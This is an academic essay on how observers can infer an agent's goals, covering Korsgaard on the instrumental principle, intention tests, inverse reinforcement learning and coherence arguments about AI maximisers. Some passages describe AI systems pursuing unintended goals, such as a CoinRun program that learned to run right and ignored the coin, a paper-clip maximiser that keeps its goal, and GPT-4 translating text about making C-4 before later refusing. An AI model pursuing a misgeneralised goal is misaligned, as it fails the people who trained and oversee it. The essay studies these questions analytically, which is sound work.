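Most philosophers accept that we should take the means to our ends, a requirement they call the instrumental principle. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, asks what gives this principle its authority. Her target is a view she attributes to David Hume, on which a person's end is whatever he wants most, and what he wants most is shown by what he does. Her argument against it runs roughly as follows:

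1. A principle can guide someone only if he could violate it by his own lights.
2. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever he pursues.
3. Then anything he does counts as pursuing his end, and he can never fail to take the means to it.
4. So the instrumental principle cannot guide him, because it rules nothing out.
5. If the principle does guide us, our ends must be something other than what we happen to pursue.

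The observer has no way to record in her notes that the alchemist failed to do what he had set out to do. When he lights the furnace, she writes that he preferred heating lead, and when he means to light it but stays in bed, she writes that he preferred staying in bed.

The phrase "by his own lights" excludes ordinary mistakes. In *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999), someone adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. She has her facts wrong, but nothing is wrong with her will. If people could go wrong only in this way, the instrumental principle would just describe what they do once they have the facts. "You ought to see a dentist" would then predict that you would go if you understood the state of your tooth, much as "he ought to be home by now" makes a prediction about someone's journey. Korsgaard objects that a reliable prediction is not a requirement.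 Even if people always cried and stamped their feet when criticised, we would not conclude that reason requires them to.

Someone who wants to define ends by dispositions can answer that a single act does not determine an agent's end. Suppose the alchemist wakes late, curses, runs to the workshop and tells his apprentice to wake him earlier tomorrow. If his end is whatever he is disposed to correct himself towards, then he failed to pursue it when he stayed in bed. This is a good answer to the third step, because it allows for error and uses only dispositions.

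Inferring an agent's end from his dispositions works less well when they conflict. The alchemist might drag himself back from the tavern to the furnace every Monday, but by Saturday tell himself that he works too hard and belongs in the tavern. Each tendency corrects the other. The observer could count the stronger or more frequent one as his end, but then she would be deciding which days were lapses by choosing that criterion. For Korsgaard, the alchemist decides this himself by willing an end. Willing an end, as opposed to wanting it, means setting yourself to bring it about, and someone who has done that has a standard for judging which of his days are lapses.

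Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, defends a Humean theory that he thinks can allow for error without this act of will. His example is Amelia, who regularly says things that start quarrels with her overbearing mother. She does not want the quarrels, so her conduct departs from what she is pursuing. Suppose she then pursues harmony in the hope of a healthier relationship, which she could achieve only by standing up to her mother. Now what she pursues departs from her end, which Hubin takes to be what she values in itself.

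Hubin also doubts the first step. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter told people to give someone electric shocks. A person who refused because he thought it wrong to harm the innocent was guided by that principle, even though the shocks were fake and he could not have violated it by pressing the button. Hubin finds a better diagnosis in the king in *The Little Prince*, who will command a sunset but waits until evening to do it. The king's orders have no authority because he fits them to what will happen anyway. An observer who fits ends to conduct makes the same mistake, and Hubin blames the doctrine of revealed preference for it.

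Korsgaard expected this kind of reply. She argued that if a person ought to pursue what he really wants over what tempts him at the moment, then his real wants have an authority that the instrumental principle does not explain. Hubin answers that this only restates what the Humean believed all along. He seems right that the argument does not show that people must choose their ends, but it does show that an observer cannot infer a person's ends from each act taken alone. Still, a person can value something without having it as a purpose. The alchemist may value peace between two distant kingdoms and not intend to do anything about it. Bratman's notion of settling on an end is still needed to distinguish the two.

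Korsgaard's own account has trouble explaining how anyone could violate the instrumental principle. She holds that you will an end only if you determine yourself to take the means. It seems to follow that someone who neglects the means has not willed the end, and so has not violated the principle. Douglas Lavin raised a version of this problem in 2004. Fix reports that Lavin thinks that if the capacity to act is partly the capacity to follow a principle, it cannot also be the capacity to violate it. *Against All Reason?* is more sceptical. It argues that an acceptable instrumental principle must be one that people can violate and one that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and that no interpretation meets both conditions.

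Korsgaard compares the principle to the rules of English grammar, which describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English. This suggests a solution, because people can speak English badly and still be speaking it. An addict who has resolved to stop might have the end of stopping while governing himself by it only in part. But then willing an end comes in degrees, and there may be no sharp line between someone who has adopted an end but keeps failing and someone who never adopted it.

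### Commitment without approval

Korsgaard believes that committing yourself to an end includes endorsing it. Otherwise, she thinks, you would have nothing to say to yourself when you were tired or tempted. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that ends depend on commitment but denies that they depend on endorsement. A man in a spiteful mood might resolve to burn all his roommate's books without thinking there is anything good about doing so. He could still fail at what he resolved to do, for instance by forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen.

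People who act against their better judgement can be very resourceful. Wallace describes someone who decides to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, though she thinks she shouldn't, and tracks down the one shop in town that will sell it, which he calls "cleverness". If she had decided to get the rum but made no move towards the shop, she would have been inconsistent, even though she thinks she should not have it.

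Wallace explains this by reading the instrumental principle as a rule about combinations of attitudes, an idea he takes from John Broome. If you intend to do X, and believe that you can do X only by doing Y, you must either intend to do Y or give up your intention to do X. It does not follow that you ought to do Y. The woman who wants rum can satisfy the rule equally well by giving up her intention to get it and going to bed.

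An adopted purpose is easier to ascribe because the observer does not have to show that the alchemist thinks gold is worth having. He could be committed to making it and still believe that he is wasting his life. The observer can instead watch what he does when he learns that gold requires a hotter fire. If he is rational and committed to making gold, he will either build a better furnace or give up on making it.

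However, commitment to an end does not extend to everything that comes with pursuing it. To teach his class at eleven, Wallace has to set off in the car by half past ten, and he will crush acorns on the way. He intends to leave by then, but not to crush the acorns. An observer who follows the car sees both happen every time and needs a way to tell which one Wallace intends.

### What if the outcome were secured anyway?

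In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for whether an agent intends an outcome of its action. It does if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them.

In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, and that he would regret the loss of the car by 1. Lighting the fire then gives him 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. Now secure various outcomes in advance, so that they happen whatever he does:

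| Outcome secured in advance | Bob lights the fire | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| He gets the money | 5 | 10 |
| The car is destroyed | 5 | −1 |
| He gets the money and the car is destroyed | 5 | 9 |
| The garage burns down, and the car with it | 5 | 5 |

If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would be just as keen to light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. In the last row, lightning is certain to burn the garage and the insurer will pay. Doing nothing is then just as good as lighting the fire, so he also intends to burn the garage, as a means of getting the money. The alchemist, if he really could make gold by heating lead, would intend to heat the lead in the same sense.

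In the formal version, a causal model shows how the agent's decision and chance events together produce the things it cares about. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ some other policy that it could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set would do. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps the car out of Bob's intentions. Securing the money and the car together would stop him, but the money would have stopped him by itself. Ward and colleagues test sets of outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Their example is a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and who would keep her money if she could get only one of these.

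They also fix outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference. A recommendation program may earn its reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it did not intend the user to fall asleep if that would have happened whatever the program showed.

This is the subjective version of the definition, because the model represents the agent's beliefs and the utilities are the agent's own. In a well-known example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but in his own model the pedestrian is someone else, so he did not intend this death.

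In the behavioural version, the model represents the world as it is, and the observer does not need to know the agent's utilities. She fixes an outcome at the value that the agent's policy gives it and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had this effect, the agent counts as intending the outcome. This version therefore helps little with ends that the policy never achieves.

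Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose an optimal policy however the observer intervenes, and it must keep its present policy π over an alternative π′ only if π is strictly better. Fixing an outcome at the value it already has under π does not change how well π does. So if the agent then switches to π′, π′ must be at least as good, which is what the subjective version requires. Conversely, if π′ has become at least as good, an optimal agent will switch, provided it does not break ties in favour of π. The tie-breaking condition matters in the last row of the table, where Bob is indifferent. If he lit the fire anyway, the observer would miss that he intended to burn the garage.

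The observer's causal model also has to match the agent's. Ward and colleagues give an example of a mismatch with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user asked it to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user repeated the request and added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was secured. But telling an agent that an outcome is secure usually tells it something else as well. GPT-4 may have learned from the added sentence what the text was about, in which case, at the first request, it was like Louis before he recognised the pedestrian. Or the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

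The test worked better on programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had learned the game on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, the program kept running right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

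A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, because it switches off the heating if someone else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it most appropriate for those best described as rational. The test can identify the outcome that keeps an agent acting as it does, but the agent need not have adopted that outcome or be able to give it up.

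### When is a machine's goal its own?

The people who train an AI system want it to do something well, but the system does not necessarily have that as its own goal. Insects live in complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they need not understand what those instincts achieve. Similarly, a program might make a fortune on the stock market without understanding how its trades affect society.

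Some AI safety researchers therefore define a system's own goals by the thinking that produces its behaviour. On their definition, a system with its own goals understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects. It considers a wide range of plans, including long ones, and chooses between them by the value of their outcomes, even distant ones. It acts as a unit to carry out the plan it judges best, and adapts the plan when circumstances change. Each of these abilities comes in degrees. Satellite navigation that reroutes drivers around a traffic jam is slightly sensitive to outcomes and has very little of the other abilities.

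An observer could test for these abilities by checking whether the system invents new means when its usual ones fail, as Bratman's planners do. She would also have to study how it reaches its decisions, because a system can try to achieve something and do it badly. But a system could have all these abilities and still be unable to question the end it uses them for.

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a genuinely intelligent agent can change its goals in the light of its values, which give the goals their force. An agent that could not do this would be less than fully autonomous. He is opposing a common argument that an intelligent machine would never change its final goal. According to this argument, a machine that maximises the number of paper clips will foresee that it would make fewer if it stopped caring about them, so it will never choose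 to stop. On Totschnig's view, a goal is the agent's own if the agent could drop it for a reason. The best evidence would be a system that gave up a goal because it had come to see the goal as conflicting with something it valued.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but for more mundane reasons. No system can predict the results of its actions perfectly, so it might change its utility function by accident. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as settling for an action that is good enough or avoiding risks even when this lowers expected utility, and a system that reasons this way may sometimes choose an action that alters its goal. This is a good objection to the claim that goals never change, but a system that changes its goal by accident has not reconsidered it.

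Dennis also questions whether autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal. She imagines a machine whose final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until it judges that there are enough, then makes something more useful. Totschnig would presumably say that it still lacks full autonomy, since it cannot drop its final goal. Dennis replies that many people would call its behaviour fully autonomous, and she sees no obvious reason why a fixed utility function should rule this out.

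Her example also raises a problem for applying Totschnig's criterion to people. The alchemist might give up gold because he values his family's comfort, and be unable to imagine giving up that value for anything. If his ends are his own only when he could revise every value behind them, he may have no ends of his own. It seems more reasonable to say that he has adopted the end of making gold, which he could abandon for a reason, and to leave open whether he ever adopted the value that would give him the reason. By the same standard, Dennis's machine has adopted the goal of making paper clips, even though someone else gave it the aim of serving humanity.

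Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde hold that only self-maintaining systems have norms of their own, so the ability to plan is not enough. A bacterium, for instance, has to take in food to keep rebuilding itself. Swimming away from sugar is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks, whereas a thermostat lasts just as well in a cold room. On this view, the way a system exists takes the place of a decision to adopt an end. An observer would check whether the system's activity renews the processes on which that activity depends. A chess program would presumably fail this test however far ahead it planned, because winning does nothing to keep its computer running.

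This view can explain why food is good for the alchemist, but it has more difficulty explaining why gold is. He breathes lead fumes every day to make gold, and if staying alive were his only standard, he should have stopped years ago.

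## Does behaviour settle which goal a system has?

On each of the four views, a system's behaviour is at least evidence about its goals. Suppose an observer had all of this evidence about the alchemist, so that she knew his whole policy, including what he would do if the price of lead doubled, the furnace cracked, or a stranger offered him a gold ring. Several results in decision theory and machine learning imply that she still could not work out his goal without further assumptions about him. Other results identify assumptions that would be enough.

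### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that a given policy maximises, whatever the policy is. The trick is to treat complete histories as the outcomes, where a history lists everything the agent observes and does. Give utility 1 to every history in which each act is one that the policy would take at that point, and 0 to all the others. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no policy can do better. (In Shah's own version the agent earns 1 at every step where it does what the policy would do, which has the same effect.)

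McGregor and colleagues found a permissible attribution for every system by inventing an environment for it. Here the observer can leave the alchemist's beliefs as they are, or even suppose they are all true, and account for his behaviour through the utility function alone, by saying that he wants to light the furnace on exactly those mornings when he lights it.

Assigning utilities to histories also removes apparent inconsistencies. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes a trader who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. She ends up with an apple again and threepence less, so her preferences look circular. But if outcomes are distinguished by when they occur, she may prefer a banana to an apple at the first swap, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third, and these preferences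 don't conflict.

This is compatible with the fact that no utility function on sums of money fits the usual choices in Allais's gambles. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms restrict choices between lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes. Shah points out that if the observer knows what every act leads to, and sees only which history the agent brings about, the axioms require only a transitive ranking. The observer can always supply one by ranking the chosen history above the rest.

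Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, but we would hardly say that either has a goal.

An observer can resist this result fairly easily. She would have to know the policy already to write down such a utility function, so the function would never help her predict anything. Dennett made the same complaint about the lectern. Rival descriptions that cite ordinary beliefs and desires are harder to dismiss.

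### Trading belief against desire

Hausman objects to revealed preference theory partly because a choice shows what someone prefers only given what that person believes. Ramsey and Savage tried to solve this by inferring beliefs and preferences together, but their methods depend on an assumption that we cannot fully test by observing choices.

Suppose the alchemist can have one of two tickets. Each pays the same purse of silver, one if it rains tomorrow and the other if it stays dry, and he takes the rain ticket. Perhaps he thinks rain is likelier. Or perhaps he would need the silver more if it rained, because his roof leaks. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0 in either weather. Here are three ways to describe him:

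| | Probability of rain, dry | Utility of the purse in rain, dry | Value of the rain ticket | Value of the dry ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second observer | 0.25, 0.75 | 8, 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third observer | 2/3, 1/3 | 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |

The value of each ticket is a probability multiplied by a utility, and the products are the same in every row. The second observer halved the probability of rain and doubled the utility of silver in the rain. For dry weather she multiplied the probability by 3/2 and the utility by 2/3. If she rescales the utilities of every other prize in the same way, she and the first observer will agree about every bet on the weather that anyone could offer him.

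This works in general. Let P(s) be the probability of state s and u(s, x) the utility of outcome x in that state. Choose any other probabilities P′ that are zero only where P is, and let

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × P(s) / P′(s).

Then P′(s)u′(s, x) = P(s)u(s, x), so every option has the same expected utility as before.

The third observer follows Savage, who assumed that an outcome is as good in one state as in another. Savage's axioms rule out only some violations of this assumption. The alchemist would break them if he preferred silver to nothing in the rain and nothing to silver in the dry. But his choices can satisfy all six axioms even if silver matters more to him in one state than in the other. If rain doubles the value of every prize, the third observer will conclude that he thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather. If the first observer is right, he thinks the two are equally likely.

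An observer who already knows either an agent's beliefs or its utilities can work out the other from its choices. Levine gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and whose only aim is to cure the patient. An experimenter can vary the chance of the condition that decides which treatment works, note where the agent switches, and calculate how effective the agent believes each treatment is. She could not calculate this without knowing the agent's aim.

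### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Engineers face a similar problem when they want a machine to learn a task, such as driving, that is easier to demonstrate than to specify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or to moves between them, and the machine looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

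In the simplest version, the observer knows the agent's complete policy and how its actions change its situation. She also assumes that the agent knows this too, and that its policy is optimal. Let R list the reward for each situation, and let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each of the others under the policy. The value of a situation is its own reward plus the value of what follows, reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

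V = R + γPV.

Now let Pₐ be the corresponding table for an agent that takes action a in every situation. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal if and only if, in every situation and for every action a,

PV ≥ PₐV.

Following the policy now must lead to a future at least as good, on average, as taking any other action now and then returning to the policy. If every reward is zero, every value is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so every policy is consistent with the system having no preferences at all.

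Suppose the alchemist is always either in his workshop or at the market, and each day he can stay or go to the other place. His policy is to return to the workshop whenever he is at the market, and otherwise to stay there. The value of the workshop is R(workshop)/(1 − γ), and the value of the market is R(market) + γR(workshop)/(1 − γ). The first is at least as large as the second exactly when

R(workshop) ≥ R(market).

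Although the observer knows everything the agent would do, she cannot tell whether he loves the workshop and hates the market, slightly prefers the workshop, or does not care where he is.

Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this method assigns a reward of 1 to the workshop and 0 to the market. These values are usable, but nothing in his behaviour suggests that he gets so little from the market.

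Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the kinds of ambiguity. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what is optimal in any environment. Such changes are only a choice of units, as with utilities. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, because an agent that does not care what happens may behave exactly like one that does.

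Other ambiguities result from watching the agent in only one environment. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and choose a shortest path that passes through y when there is one. Both descriptions fit the agent's moves in the original maze, but an experimenter can move the walls so that the two descriptions predict different routes.

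How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on why the observer wants a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants a machine to imitate a driver can use any inferred reward that helps the machine learn, even if it has nothing to do with the driver's real motives. An observer who wants to know those motives cannot use such a reward.

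### When the agent makes mistakes

All these methods assume that the agent chooses optimally, or at least that the observer knows how its choices differ from the optimal ones. People make systematic mistakes, and an observer watching the alchemist does not know in advance which of his acts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she can infer if she has to work out both his reward function and his way of reasoning at once.

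They call his way of reasoning a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner contains all his biases and errors, including his chemistry. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together yield the policy she has seen.

One candidate is a fairly sensible planner combined with a desire for gold. But for every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

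(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The alchemist might therefore hate gold and reliably choose what he should judge to be the worst way to avoid it. A third possibility is that his reward function is zero everywhere and his planner sends him to the furnace whatever the rewards are. All three descriptions yield the same policy, and the policy covers everything he would do, so watching him for longer cannot show which description is correct. Putting him in new environments cannot show it either, because the opposite planner with the opposite reward matches the original there too.

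The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. Their argument that this does not help runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. This adds only a few instructions, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
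2. Someone who has the policy can construct a trivial pair from it, such as zero reward with a planner that always returns this policy. This also adds only a few instructions.
3. The trivial pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds two minus signs, so wanting gold and hating it are about equally simple too.

The argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations have short codes. Someone could design a language that gives the true description a very short code, but they would already need to know which description is true.

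Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the description we would accept is more complicated than the trivial ones. Such a description has to specify which acts are mistakes and how serious they are, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, the respondents gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

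One might object that nobody could hate gold while reliably acting as if they wanted it. If wanting something partly consists in tending to bring it about, as functionalists hold, the reversed description only swaps the meanings of "want" and "hate". This seems right when the reversal covers everything the agent does, but it doesn't rule out smaller reversals. When the alchemist stays in the tavern on a Saturday, he may be doing what he wants or failing to do it. Both descriptions fit his policy if we change the planner to match, and both use the word "want" intelligibly.

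The choice matters to anyone who tries to help him. A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could try to keep him in the tavern, or out of it, against his own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and conclude that she cannot deduce them from observation. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one example.

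### Choosing the environment

An observer who assumes that the agent is rational can learn much more. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose what the agent's actions do can measure the rewards as precisely as she likes. In the first stage of their method, she pairs situations and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best situation, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst.

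In the second stage, she makes the agent stay in the best or worst situation once it enters. In every other situation, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble between those two. She can then find each situation's reward by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, with situations in place of prizes. She can use the method on every situation at once, so measuring the rewards of a hundred situations to within 0.01 would take only about twenty experiments.

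The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally in every environment, which requires it to understand each new one. It also assumes that the agent's rewards depend only on the situation it is in, stay the same from one experiment to the next, and are not all equal. The experimenter must be able to see the agent's complete policy and make any action lead to any situation.

Amin and Singh call the last assumption unrealistic, and they also tested a case where the experimenter could only build walls in a maze. One of the maze's hundred squares was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method using a single maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective for identifying the rewards.

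Mistakes can also be informative if they follow a known pattern. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent chooses with some randomness, an observer can recover its rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in sufficiently different environments or acting on the same rewards with two different discount factors. A perfectly rational agent reveals only that it prefers one action to another, but if an agent errs more often when less is at stake, the frequency of its errors also reveals how much it prefers one to the other.

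None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. An agent with the opposite rewards that acted to minimise them would make the same choices in every maze, so Amin and Singh's experimenter would report its rewards with the wrong sign. The experimenter can exclude such an agent only by assuming that the agent is rational.

### Ambiguities that do no harm

An observer may not need to know the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which ambiguities each kind of evidence leaves in the reward function, and which of these matter for each use of it. The evidence is good enough for a given use if all the reward functions that fit it give the same result for that use.

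They prove that the policy of an agent with the usual kind of random error, the kind that MacDermott and colleagues used to model the mouse, leaves exactly two ambiguities. One is potential shaping. Imagine paying the alchemist a bonus whenever he enters a place and charging him the same when he leaves, with an allowance for the discount. If Φ is the size of the bonus for each place, a move from s to s′ gains an extra

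γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a long series of moves, each bonus cancels the next charge, and only the charge for leaving the starting place remains. He pays that whatever he does next, so the scheme never changes which course of action is best.

The other ambiguity concerns chance outcomes. Suppose that heating lead turns it grey or black with equal probability. The alchemist may value each result at 1, or he may value black at 2 and grey at 0. Heating lead is worth 1 on average in both cases, so both reward functions predict the same choices, and either is enough to compute his best policy in this workshop.

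Suppose he gets a new furnace that always turns lead grey. If he values each result at 1, heating lead is still worth 1 to him. If he values only black, heating lead is worth nothing. Offered something worth 0.5 to him for the lead, he would refuse in the first case and accept in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the effects of an action change, because for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits all of the original behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment.

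The results assume unlimited data, a finite number of situations, and an agent whose errors follow the assumed pattern. The failure in the new environment also depends on letting the reward vary with the result of a move. If the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, as in Amin and Singh's experiments, this ambiguity disappears. But an observer who restricts the alchemist's reward in this way assumes that he does not care what colour the lead turns.

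Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a fully accurate model of how people's choices relate to their rewards. Most methods assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, though psychologists have found otherwise. Skalse and Abate describe an earlier study in which models that were wrong in such ways led to large errors in the inferred rewards, while better models led to smaller errors. This gives some reason to build better models, but the size of the remaining error depends on facts about the person that the observer does not have.

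### Must a capable system maximise something?

Some writers on AI risk have argued that we can know something about the goals of a very capable system before watching it at all. Bales sets out a version inspired by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
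2. A sufficiently capable system will not be open to such exploitation, because its developers will have put a great deal of work into making it competent.
3. So it will satisfy the axioms, and will behave as if it maximised expected utility.

People who worry about such systems often add that a powerful maximiser of even a slightly wrong utility function would be dangerous.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems people cite for the first step supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, describes agents who satisfy four axioms and does not show what happens to agents who violate them. The support has to come from money pumps. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, offers one for each axiom except continuity, for which he has only a near equivalent. Someone who will not accept any risk of death for money violates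 continuity, and may pay a fixed price to avoid any such risk, however small. This looks unwise, but she gets a lower risk for her money, so she has not suffered the certain loss that a money pump requires.

The argument for completeness is also open to doubt. Suppose the alchemist cannot rank a post in Prague against a workshop with two furnaces or against a workshop with one. He might trade the two-furnace workshop for the post, then the post for the one-furnace workshop, and end with less than he had. Thornley replies that the alchemist can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option he has already turned down, so after giving up the two-furnace workshop he would refuse the one-furnace workshop. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept this reply in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) and conclude that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximiser.

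Bales doubts the second step too. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's own ranking is transitive. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still survive in competitive markets, probably because rivals seldom have the chance to exploit such cycles. Fraudsters usually rely on false information, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Perfect consistency also takes effort and computation that developers could spend on other abilities. Bales accepts that pressure to avoid exploitation may still push systems towards maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely, and this weaker claim seems right.

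The most serious objection would remain even if the argument succeeded. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, so we learn nothing about a system from being told that it maximises one. Shah's twitching robot maximises one, and nobody can exploit it, because it has nothing it is trying to keep. Requiring the system to be intelligent would not exclude the robot, since it might understand how to change the world and still go on twitching if it doesn't use that knowledge to choose its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but this is a fact about people that doesn't follow from the axioms.

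### Restricting the outcomes

The best reply is that the argument was meant only to cover systems that care about natural kinds of outcomes, such as money, territory or gold, so the observer should consider only utility functions over those. MacDermott and colleagues similarly excluded utility functions over a system's own actions.

The exploitation argument needs this restriction anyway. If Bales's trader really values bananas at the first swap and carrots at the second, she has bought three things she wanted for a penny each. We can call her exploited only if we assume that she cares about which food and how many pennies she ends up with, and not about when she makes each swap. With the restriction, the claim that a system maximises expected utility can be false, just as purchases can violate Afriat's condition once the list of goods is fixed.

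The observer has to restrict the beliefs she ascribes as well as the utilities, or she could still explain any choice by inventing a suitable belief. Bales suggests assuming that a capable system's probabilities roughly follow the evidence. That is plausible for many subjects, but it would make it hard to explain why the alchemist heats lead, since he believes, against the evidence, that this will produce gold.

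One possible justification for the restriction on utilities is simplicity. Bales mentions that simple utility functions are easier to compute and that successful agents may favour simplicity. Shah similarly expects a system that contains an explicit utility function to pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple to fit inside it. However, a short description is not enough, because by the reasoning that Armstrong and Mindermann use, "do what a good planner who wanted gold would do" is hardly longer than "get gold", and it is a utility function over actions. It does take more work to apply. A system can check whether it has gold without planning anything, but to check whether it has acted like a gold-seeker, it would first have to work out what a gold-seeker would do.

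The system's history can also give us a reason to expect a utility function over results. Competition affects an agent through what others can take from it, so it favours consistency about resources but not about twitching. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually reward results in the world. But Levine warns that a trained system often does not adopt its reward as its own goal, especially once its surroundings change. For example, the program that learned to run right in CoinRun did not adopt the goal of getting the coin. So even if a trained system has a utility function over results, they may not be the results the developers rewarded.

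A further reason is that no real observer knows an agent's complete policy. She has seen the alchemist on some mornings and wants to predict what he will do on others. Shah's utility function has no value for a new situation until someone specifies what he would do there, whereas she can make a prediction straight away if she assumes he wants gold. If that prediction comes true in situations unlike those she has already seen, she has evidence for the restriction as well as for the goal.

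But the observer can restrict the outcomes too much. Shah notes that utilities over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything we care about. If the alchemist wants gold, he will be glad of the stranger's ring, but if he wants to have made gold, the ring may be worth no more to him than the lead he could trade it for. A snapshot of his purse would look the same whether he had made the gold or accepted it as a gift. To describe that purpose, the observer has to include some of his history in the outcomes, but not everything he does. The axioms don't determine how much to include, so she has to decide from what she knows about alchemists.

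## Whose description of the situation counts?

An observer who ascribes goals to an agent has to list the agent's options, the possible states of the world and the outcomes. But the agent acts on its own picture of these things, not on the observer's list. The alchemist's observer listed the outcome as "hot lead" because she knew what would come out of the furnace, but the alchemist expected gold. Powers objected that psychologists described behaviour from their own point of view instead of the behaving system's. Decision theorists face a further problem, because whether an agent looks consistent can depend on how the observer describes the outcomes.

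### The last apple

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. The example comes from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. Let x stand for taking nothing, y for taking the first apple and z for taking another just like it, and let C(S) be what she chooses from a set S. Then

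C({x, y}) = x, but C({x, y, z}) = y.

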